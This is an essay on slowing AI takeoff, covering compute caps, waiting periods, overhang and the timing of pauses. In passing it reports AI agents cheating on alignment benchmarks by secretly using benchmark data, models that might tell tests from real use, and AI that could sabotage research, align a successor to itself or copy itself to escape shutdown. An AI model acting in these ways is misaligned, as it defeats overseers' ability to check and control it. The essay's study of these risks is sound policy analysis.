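Fist and Khan write that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's review covered three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Anyone who judged Anthropic's progress by its products would have missed these models.

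Counting these internal models made a fairly modest difference to the measured acceleration this time. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the acceleration is visible only if one counts them, which seems too strong. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer unreleased models. But the same few months of secrecy would hide far more progress in a faster takeoff. Fist and Khan can't rule out jumps as large as Mythos every week, or even every day.

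Developers can let outsiders examine their work, as Anthropic did when it gave METR about 11 weeks of access to its data and staff. But the public learned much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

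Publishing the best evidence of a takeoff could speed the takeoff up, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's judgement largely on trust. A government inspector could examine the evidence without publishing it, and a law could require companies to give that access. Inspectors would have to work continuously, because if capability doubled every month, it would rise almost sixfold during an 11-week assessment, and the findings would be out of date by the end.

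### Rewards and dependence

If OpenAI paused for a month today, Rodriguez says, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If one of them had fully automated its research, it might do several months' worth of work in that time, and the AIs doing its research would be improving throughout. The same pause would then set OpenAI back much further, so competitive pressure grows as automation approaches.

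Commercial pressure grows too. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's pace had doubled while Amodei was calling for a slowdown and the company was preparing what could be the biggest stock market flotation ever. The doubling is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because METR's data end less than seven weeks after Amodei's call of 12 September, which is too soon for a company to have visibly changed course. But the flotation gives Anthropic more shareholders who would lose money if it stopped.

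But the harm a mistake could do also rises. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks here for himself, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). A chief executive who agreed with him would have more reason to stop as the reward came nearer, because coming first would be worth little if the winner lost control of its models. One who put the risk at 1% would think mostly about the reward. How strongly the reward motivates developers therefore depends on how dangerous they believe AI is, and new evidence could change those beliefs.

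Dependence on AI is a weaker obstacle to slowing down than it may seem. Rodriguez notes that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as before. A bank that had rebuilt its customer service around a current model would lose only the improvements it was expecting.

Withdrawing a model that is already in use would be much harder. If a serious fault were found a year after release, every business that relied on the model would have to replace it or stop part of its work. Developers depend on their models too. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work, and OpenAI also uses AI models to monitor other AI models. Switching off all these models at once could leave its staff with software they struggled to maintain and fewer ways to spot an attack.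 The company could avoid much of this by switching to older models it understood better, if it had kept them working and its staff had practised the change.

### Chips as a brake

Even if a company deletes its newest model, its rivals keep any methods they have already learned. Westover points out that thieves could also steal a company's algorithmic discoveries and use them to build a dangerous model that the company itself hadn't finished. Carlsmith thinks governments would find algorithmic research much harder to monitor than computing power, because it doesn't depend in the same way on large and expensive equipment. Governments might have to watch researchers so closely that the surveillance itself became frightening.

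Methods and weights are of little use without chips, though, and chips are the main reason to think a takeoff can be stopped. Carlsmith notes that the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips relies on a few companies, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. By default, AI companies run these chips in large data centres that need a lot of power and infrastructure. Governments can find and inspect these data centres and, in an emergency, shut them down. Cutting the power would stop even an AI model that improves a hundred times faster than today's, unless it had already copied itself elsewhere.

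Only a few companies train frontier models, so a government would have few decision-makers to deal with. Political will can also appear quickly after a vivid event. Amodei credits Mythos with making the risks to cybersecurity undeniable, and says many policymakers have since become more open to action. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI imposed strict controls on its own training and testing.

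A dramatic incident may come too late, or may draw attention to the wrong danger. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until those effects are no longer easy to manage. Mythos prompted a strong response to hacking, but a model that quietly distorted safety research might never shock the public as much.

Control over chips also becomes less effective with time, as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with 10% of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. If AI researchers doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, those times would fall to about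 13 months and a little over two years. A pause might lengthen them by leaving fewer chips for experiments.

A limit on computing power would have to tighten as algorithms improved. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years and perhaps a fair amount longer, that nobody was building and deploying AI that could end the world. He is much less hopeful about a pause lasting decades.

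### Two kinds of early takeoff

People sometimes say that an "early" takeoff would be especially hard to slow. They could mean a takeoff that starts soon, perhaps in 2027 rather than 2035, or the first stage of any takeoff.

The first stage should be the easiest time to slow down, because doublings still take months, people still do much of the research, and a delayed decision does comparatively little harm. If a takeoff has begun at Anthropic, it appears to be at this stage. METR found that the company's researchers use AI mostly as an assistant, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But people also have the least evidence at this stage that they need to slow down.

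A takeoff that starts soon would also be harder to slow, because governments would have had little time to pass laws, train inspectors or work out how to verify an international agreement. Such a takeoff could still be slow, however. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about catastrophe expect AGI very soon, followed by a slow takeoff.

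One reason to expect that combination is that a takeoff starting soon would have less hardware to run on. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's stock of chips triples every year. A takeoff that began three years sooner would start with one twenty-seventh as many chips, so the company could run fewer AI researchers and experiments. Each doubling might then take longer, and governments would have fewer data centres to inspect.

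AGI might arrive early because it needs less computation than people expected, in which case each chip could run more AI researchers and the smaller stock of chips would constrain a takeoff less. In Davidson's 2023 model, a very fast takeoff is more likely if AGI needs less computation. Today's stock isn't small either, if Chan and Winter are right in estimating that it could run millions of automated researchers. A shortage of hardware might slow a takeoff that began in the next few years, but it would be risky to count on it.

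### Physical and political limits

Secrecy, rising rewards and dependence are mainly political obstacles. Nothing about the technology would prevent a determined government from demanding access to internal models and applying the same limit to every developer in its territory while leaving existing products running, though it might not do so.

Some of the other obstacles would remain even with strong political will. A government can order a company to prove that a model is safe, but the order won't produce a test that the model can't distinguish from real use. A government also can't recall a method once it has leaked. And if capability doubles every month, inspections and negotiations will fall behind, because people can't review evidence and reach agreements that quickly.

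Despite these limits, a government could shut down the data centres it knows about at almost any stage of a takeoff. But the limits would make it harder to know when to do so, and harder to keep the capability from reappearing on other chips a few years later.

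## How much time does each kind of restraint buy?

One way to compare kinds of restraint is to estimate how long each would delay AI from reaching a given capability. The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 version. A forecaster runs the model with and without a restriction and compares the dates at which AI reaches some milestone. Repeating this with many different assumptions gives a median delay.

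Lifland uses two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research, and so can fully automate it. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work, which comes close to AGI. Gould and Bostock use a later milestone, superintelligence. In the table, the compute-cap estimate comes from Larsen and Dean, and the tenfold-cut estimate comes from a modified version of the same model.

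| Restraint | Main assumptions | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Lasts throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Same | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Same | Superintelligence | 37 days |
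| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Same | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Lasts throughout takeoff | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | Starts in January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |
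| Tenfold cut in research compute | Number of chips stays fixed afterwards | End of takeoff | Takeoff lasts about 6 times as long |

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. Lifland supports a 60- to 90-day wait as a first step but wants a longer one.

### Postponing one training run

Postponing pretraining, the first phase of building a model, by six weeks gains only two or three days because the rest of the company keeps working. Its researchers can also use the wait to improve the previous model with further training.

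The company does lose the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the model would have made research 6% faster, for example, the company would lose 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. If the model would have made research 50% faster, the company would lose three weeks.

This reasoning assumes that the dangerous capabilities are still some time away. If the postponed model itself would have had them, and the company could not have reached them sooner another way, the delay could be close to the full six weeks. Lifland also suspects that the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low.

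A company would gain more time by stopping all its capability research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce a temporary halt by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Each week of such a halt would delay AI by about a week at first, but developers might recover some of that time later. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to a burst of progress only if it ends or fails suddenly and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been without it. Raising the limit gradually avoids this burst.

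### Waiting periods

A waiting period keeps only the newest models out of capability research, so how much it slows a company depends on how quickly AI is speeding up research.

Suppose better AI makes research 1% faster every day. A company with a 14-day wait uses AI that is 14 days behind, so its research runs about 14% slower than it otherwise would. Over 100 days, it loses about 14 days. More generally, for short waits,

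delay ≈ w × ln F

where w is the length of the wait and F is how many times faster better AI makes research over the whole period. Each doubling of research speed costs the company about 0.7 of the wait. If AI makes research eight times faster, a 60-day wait costs about 125 days. Gould and Bostock got 126 days from the full model. The close match is partly luck, since the full model is far more complicated, but the formula does explain why a waiting period tends to gain a small multiple of its own length.

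It also explains why the delay grows during the takeoff. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by up to five. If AI never sped up research, the rule would gain no time, though the company would also lose very little progress. Amodei calls the wait a control rod for the automation loop, which is a fair comparison in that the rule slows a company most when the loop is strongest.

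A much longer wait would have a much larger effect. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The formula overstates the effect of waits this long. If research speed would otherwise double every four months, an exact calculation from the same assumptions shows three doublings taking about 27 months instead of 12. Lifland and colleagues also see a benefit in delaying when AI that could sabotage research, or align the next model to itself, starts working on that research.

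These estimates depend on the rule covering every improvement. Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and Lifland calls it generous to assume that this would include each incremental model. If it didn't, a developer might produce a series of small updates, each too minor to trigger the wait, and use each one immediately. After six months, its researchers could be working with a much better model without ever having had to wait.

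### Cutting research compute

A cap on compute slows experiments, AI researchers and training runs at once. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would cover any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.

Under the AI Futures approach, a company with a tenth of the research compute would progress at more than a tenth of the speed, because it can find better algorithms to make up for some of the missing chips.

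Let E be the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model, T the computing power it spends on training each year, and S its software efficiency. A new algorithm makes future training more productive but does nothing for training the company has already done. E therefore increases by T × S a year, and its growth rate is

growth rate of E = T × S / E

If the number of chips is fixed, this settles at the growth rate of S. The fraction rises when software improves faster than E grows, until the two rates match, and falls when software improves more slowly.

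Suppose two companies are alike except that the second has k times less research compute. When each reaches the same value of E, their best models are equally capable. If the second company's T is k times smaller at that point but its growth rate is only N times smaller, its software must be k/N times as efficient as the first company's. The second company has better software because it took longer to get there and found more algorithms on the way.

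Software also follows the growth law, research effort divided by Sᵇ, where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let research effort vary as compute to the power c. The second company then has kᶜ times less research effort. Its next improvement is also (k/N)ᵇ times harder to find, because it has already used up more of the easy ideas. Together these give

N = kᶜ × (k/N)ᵇ

which rearranges to

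N = k^((c+b)/(1+b))

For a tenfold cut with c = 0.6 and b = 0.8, N is about 6, the product of two factors. The cut reduces research effort about fourfold. When the smaller company reaches a given capability, its software is about 1.7 times as efficient as the larger company's was at that capability, which makes the next improvement about 1.5 times harder to find.

If b is close to zero, ideas hardly get harder to find, so the company can replace the missing chips with better algorithms using little extra research. The slowdown is then just the fall in research effort, kᶜ, or about fourfold. If b is very large, the company can find almost no further improvements to its algorithms, so it has to do the same training with a tenth of the chips, which takes ten times as long.

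The formula describes the slowdown once the rate of progress has settled. Just after the cut, progress runs at a tenth of its former speed, because training has lost nine-tenths of its computing power and the software hasn't yet improved. It then recovers towards a sixth of its former speed.

Simulations with the modified AI Futures Model gave a median slowdown factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The figure was about five when the cut came two years before AI could fully automate coding. These comparisons hold the number of chips fixed with and without the cut. If the company would otherwise have kept buying chips for research, the cut would slow it more.

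The time gained also depends on how long the takeoff would have lasted. Slowing progress to a sixth of its speed stretches a six-month takeoff to three years, a gain of 30 months. It stretches a one-month takeoff to six months, a gain of only five.

The formula gives a rough check on Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. If c and b have the values above, cutting capability research from 64% of compute, as in their example, to 15% would slow the company about threefold. A phase that would have lasted just under six months would then take about a year and a half, which is a gain of a year. For a phase that would have lasted two months, the cap would gain only about four months.

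A cap on the share of compute also becomes less strict as the company grows. If its stock of chips tripled every year, 15% of the stock after about 16 months would provide as much computing power as 64% did at the start. A government that wanted the slowdown to last would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a stricter split, with at least 70% of compute going to customers and at least 25% to safety work. That leaves no more than 5% for capability research, which by the same formula would make progress about seven times slower than at 64%. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety work, they would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. A company would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research if its rivals could read it. Under the proposal, the government would also measure capability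 and adjust the percentages if AI was still improving too quickly.

### If computing power sets the pace

The AI Futures Model allows a takeoff to continue on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a simpler model in which it can't. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and that software improves according to

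growth rate of S ∝ Xᶜ / Sᵇ

where X is the compute a developer uses for experiments. This is the growth law again, except that experiments are the only input to research. If X grows at a steady rate, S eventually grows c/b times as fast. Training compute and software efficiency then both grow in proportion to the total compute for research and training.

Whitfill and colleagues observe that time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, this implies that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth halves, a doubling of the time horizon that used to take seven months takes 14.

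The equation has no term for AIs that do research, so in this model a company could have a million of them, each better than any human, and its software would improve no faster. With a fixed stock of chips, Xᶜ stays the same while Sᵇ keeps rising, so the growth rate of software falls towards zero. The model therefore rules out a software-driven takeoff by assumption. The paper describes this assumption as contestable and says the model stops being accurate if such a takeoff begins.

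They also tried adding human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this doesn't settle how much AI labour would matter, because a company can add AI researchers far faster than it can hire people.

To test part of the model, they compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used about the same algorithms and differed mainly in training compute. A single straight line relating log compute to log time horizon explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The relationship showed signs of levelling off at the top. They don't consider this evidence decisive, and the test provides little evidence about whether AI researchers can replace experiments.

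They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, both delays are longer.

Time horizons have grown faster than this trend since 2024, so the paper's dates already look late. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, which also counts against the paper's choice to leave out AI labour. But the paper is useful for what it implies about restraint if chips turn out to be the main constraint.

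In that case a waiting period gains no time, because better AI researchers weren't speeding up software progress. A one-off cut in compute gains a fixed amount of time. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. A company that cut its compute tenfold, then increased it at the midpoint of that range, would stay about a year and a half behind its old path. A cut from 64% to 15% would set it back about a year, which is also Larsen and Dean's estimate.

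ChinaTalk makes a similar point about American companies' lead over China. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. This reduces the risk that a cut in compute would lose the lead, but it also makes it harder for a cut to delay progress by several years.

In this model, a short pause might not cause a lasting delay. When compute is growing this fast, software efficiency returns to its long-run path with a half-life of months. If a company stopped research but kept acquiring chips, and then ended the pause abruptly, it would recover most of the lost progress fairly soon.

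Compute growth might also slow without restraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that longer projects and uncertain returns will make investors more cautious. If so, some of the delay attributed to a cap would have happened anyway.

Limits on compute slow AI down in both models, but waiting periods work only in the model where AI is speeding up research. A government that didn't know which model was closer to the truth would therefore be safer relying on a compute limit, if it could enforce one.

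### How far to trust the estimates

The exponent c in the slowdown formula comes partly from a poll of AI researchers about how much their progress depends on compute for experiments. Probably few of them have tried working with a tenth of their usual chips. If c is 0.3 instead of 0.6, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress about fourfold, and if it is 0.9, about ninefold. The largest source of uncertainty in the simulations is the current rate of software progress, which researchers also don't know well.

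The true slowdown could be smaller than calculated, because small-scale research would continue under a cap and a company short of chips would drop its least useful experiments first. The poll also asked about research by humans, and superhuman AI researchers might need fewer experiments. But some improvements require training a model from scratch, which takes far longer with fewer chips. The calculation leaves this out, so it would underestimate the slowdown if such improvements turned out to be important.

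The AI Futures Model has also changed a good deal. The December 2025 version forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor, largely because the assumed speedup of research from AI before that point was smaller. The project has since moved its forecasts earlier again, after METR's report on Anthropic. An estimated delay may change less between versions than the forecast dates do, since an error in the starting point affects the runs with and without the restriction alike. But the delay from a waiting period depends on how much AI speeds up research, which also differs between versions.

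Other observers disagree about it too. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes a naive extrapolation that puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that the evidence for rapid progress towards automated research is better than the evidence that automation will greatly speed up AI. They would set thresholds for danger first and move companies' resources away from the riskiest research only if AI crossed one.

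Most of these estimates come from people who also want a slowdown. A low figure for Amodei's measures, for example, supports Lifland's case for a pause. However, Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of their own cap. Lifland and colleagues worked out their own list of measures in less than a week and call it tentative.

Gould and Bostock, who are outside the project, got results for waiting periods close to Lifland's. Because they used the project's model, the agreement is some evidence that the calculations are right, but not that the assumptions are. Whitfill and colleagues built a separate model, but they studied a slowdown in investment and didn't test waiting periods or caps.

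All these estimates assume that companies follow the rules. Under a compute cap, a company could label capability research as safety work, or run it on chips that it reports as idle. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of the company's compute is idle. If the company secretly used all of that for capability research under a 15% cap, the cap would gain about seven months instead of a year, by the slowdown formula. Serving customers also contributes to research, since the example company trains its models on some of the output it produces for them.

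*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* therefore proposes a cap on the compute for any single training run, in addition to a hard cap on total research compute and a rising tax below it. A company that hid part of its research would then have to break another rule to use what it had learned to train a much larger model.

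## Is it better to slow down early or late, and what is the time for?

A delay reduces risk only if people do something useful with it. Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks or more, and has described some of what it is doing with the time. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 more. It had started to require that its most sensitive work be done on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and was revising the tasks and data that shape its models' behaviour. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* adds that staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in internal systems, though the count doesn't show how serious they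 were.

A company can do some of this work in weeks. Outside testing takes longer. METR spent about 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, and Congress can take several years to pass a law. If a 60- to 90-day waiting period delays AI that can do most white-collar work by up to five months, that is long enough for an assessment like METR's but not for most legislation. Alignment research is the hardest to schedule because nobody knows how much is left to do.

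### A year or two, or many years

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can find out how the behaviour arises and test remedies. He therefore expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk a lot now. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he would use the time for better-run operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model). He also wants the public to have time to deliberate about how society uses AI.

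His point about 2023 applies better to alignment research than to law. A government doesn't need a deceptive model to train inspectors or set up an agency, and a government that had started in 2023 would now be three years further along. But it would have been writing rules for risks that experts understood poorly.

Lifland thinks safety needs many years. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with what he calls the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. He and Amodei disagree mainly about whether lessons from today's models will hold for far more capable ones. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he doesn't think the same approach will be enough for superintelligence.

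Carlsmith expects the first few years of a slowdown to be the most valuable, because researchers would do the easiest work first. The AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think today's researchers aren't clever enough to solve alignment, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith guesses that most methods of doing this would take more than a decade, which is longer than he expects a pause to hold.

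### Can AI speed up safety research?

If AI could do years of alignment research in months, a short delay might be enough. The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which covers ten alignment failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

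A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, if training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70%, the method closed half the gap. The overall score for a failure was the geometric mean across its benchmarks, so it dropped to zero unless the agents improved results on every one. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. These methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

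The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

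Another test came closer to what developers hope to do, which is to have one model align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may also be too rare or new to have a benchmark.

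Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* had reported earlier in 2026 that AI agents also outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Both results are encouraging for problems where an agent can check its own progress against a score. The agents need monitoring even on these problems, because Chen and colleagues detected cheating, such as secretly using benchmark data, in 2.4% of runs.

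Much of alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) deals with these fuzzier tasks, where people struggle to judge whether an answer is right. AIs doing this research might produce a safety assessment that looks compelling but contains a serious error, even if none of them is trying to sabotage it. A developer misled by such an assessment will go ahead with a model it could have held back had it known the model was misaligned.

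These harder tasks could limit how much time AI saves. Suppose alignment would take human researchers ten years and benchmarks can check half of the work. Even if AI did that half instantly, the other half would still take five years. Capability research may speed up more, because developers can score much more of it automatically. Nobody has measured how much alignment research benchmarks can check, so we can't tell from these experiments whether Amodei or Lifland is closer to right.

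### Overhang

One objection to pausing is that the danger may only build up in the meantime. Suppose a government bans training runs above a certain size. Companies keep buying chips to serve customers, and their researchers keep finding better algorithms in small experiments. When the ban ends, a company can combine several years' worth of chips and ideas in one enormous training run. The resulting model might be far more capable than any before it, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study models of intermediate capability.

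AI Impacts notes that this burst depends on the restriction ending suddenly and on developers being able to catch up. Suppose a developer advances one step a month and will reach a dangerous capability at step 24, but stops for a year at step 0. How long the pause delays that capability depends on how much of the lost progress the developer recovers when it starts again.

| Lost progress recovered | Jump when the pause ends | Reaches step 24 | Time gained |
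|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Half | 6 steps | Month 30 | 6 months |
| All | 12 steps | Month 24 | None |

But if the danger is closer, at step 6, the pause gains six months even with full catch-up, because the developer can't pass that step until the pause ends in month 12, instead of reaching it in month 6. The developer then jumps from step 0 to step 12 at once, however, going past the dangerous point without stopping.

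A ceiling that rises gradually avoids the jump. If the government let the developer advance by at most one and a half steps a month after the pause, the developer would reach step 24 in month 28, even if it could have caught up completely. At one step a month, the full year's delay would remain.

AI Impacts doubts that developers could realistically catch up fully after a pause. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one better, and they can't get that experience by waiting. A company that pauses also loses some of the revenue, investment, researchers, useful data and help with research that a better model would bring. These losses should be larger now than a few years ago, because AI does more of the research.

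On the other hand, a narrow pause may delay a developer very little. Lifland estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks sets back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which implies that the company recovers about 95% of the lost time. The estimate comes from a model, and AI Impacts doubts that history offers a close parallel to check it against. Still, developers could plausibly catch up almost fully after postponing one run and much less after stopping all capability research.

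A restriction could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after a rival country announced a breakthrough. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone designing a ceiling to plan what will follow it. It also thinks people overstate the general claim that slowing AI causes faster progress later. Making chips more expensive or slowing the spread of research ideas, for instance, slows progress without storing up potential for faster progress later.

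### Waiting for a trigger

A company or government that can slow down only for a limited time has to choose when. AI Impacts argues that the time is more useful late, when safety researchers have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what dangerous AI will look like. A one-year pause in 2023, followed by a return to full speed, would have used up the time when it was least useful.

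Another argument for waiting until a model shows signs of danger is that early rules may be bad. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He therefore favoured if-then commitments, in which a company states what it will do if its models reach a given capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky expected the first commitments to be vague and poorly justified, and wanted companies to revise them often, as they do their products.

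Amodei now wants a law with a similar structure. According to Mynavi News, it would let authorities stop the training or deployment of any model that reached a given capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards. Developers would lose time only when their models became dangerous, and those that solved the safety problem sooner could move on sooner. This would reward safety work, unlike a limit that treats careful and careless companies alike.

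### Limiting research now

Westover compares a plan to stop only at the point of danger to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. In the example above, if halting research took six months, the developer would have to begin at step 18 to stop by step 24. If AI doubled the pace of research, the developer would have to begin at step 12. So the faster progress becomes, the earlier the developer has to begin, and the less evidence of danger anyone will have at that point.

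Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies to carry on much as before, but with official approval. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though Apollo's tests couldn't show whether it was aligned, which gives his view some support. Westover acknowledges that a stricter regulator might instead hold AI back for so long that an adversary builds it first.

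Safety cases could also discourage useful openness. If a model's misbehaviour can halt a company's work, the company has a reason to avoid releasing the model or running tests in which it might misbehave. People outside the company would then know less about what the best models can do.

Westover would limit the inputs to AI research immediately, before any test has failed. He suggests barring companies from doing AI research with models less than six months old, or with any model made after January 2026. Alternatively, the computing power they use for AI research could be capped at zero or at 10% of its end-of-2026 level. An inspector can check a model's age or count chips without deciding whether the model is safe. Slowing down now also gives others a reason to believe a company is serious, which a promise to stop later does not.

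The weakness of these limits is that they apply whether or not the research is dangerous. If the danger is five years away, the limits have drawbacks now and may have lost political support by the time they matter. Westover also concedes that it might be more secure to continue AI development until AI is good enough to help protect companies' systems, and pause then.

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Westover wants to use the time to develop a science of risk assessment, which would make good triggers possible. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, even though he expects the decisions to involve disputed judgement calls. They mainly disagree about whether to slow down before anyone can show that a model is dangerous. The poor state of testing favours some limit now, because a trigger can't work if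 nobody can tell when it has been met, but it doesn't settle how strict the limit should be.

That uncertainty is a reason to prefer adjustable limits. A regulator could begin with a mild restriction, tighten it after a failed test or a sudden acceleration, and relax it as safety research advanced. Amodei's proposed waiting period would work somewhat like this, since an agency could lengthen it well beyond 90 days. Adjustable limits also make overhang less likely, because the regulator can let developers use stored-up potential gradually. With a complete stop, the regulator can only keep the whole restriction or remove it.

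But adjustable limits are harder to run. Westover thinks the ideal would be a competent body that continually decided how much research was wise, but he doesn't think people could agree on one or write it into law. Companies would lobby over every change. Carlsmith grants that a simple worldwide stop may be worth having if anything more refined proves too complicated.

### Delayed benefits

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If safe superintelligence would cure many diseases, each year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this trade-off in 2026 from the point of view of people alive today. According to Carlsmith's summary, a pause would usually be in their interest if it lasted at most a few years, but not if it lasted a decade.

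The reasoning fits in a short formula. Let P be the chance that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe if developers built it now, and d the chance that a person dies of something else within a year. One more year's wait improves that person's chance of living to see safe superintelligence if P falls by more than about

d × (1 − P)

during the year. Carlsmith puts d at about 0.75%, from roughly 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. If P is 20%, the wait is worthwhile as long as it lowers P by at least 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom uses 2.5% for d, which raises the requirement to 2 points. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% annual risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, and a reduction of less than a tenth of a point is then enough.

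How fast the risk falls therefore matters more than how high it is. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce it fast enough to justify a pause of at least a few years, especially if we count future generations. But he criticises advocates who would continue a pause until there is a formal proof of safety, because other risks continue in the meantime. Those risks may grow, as existing AI makes it easier to engineer a pathogen.

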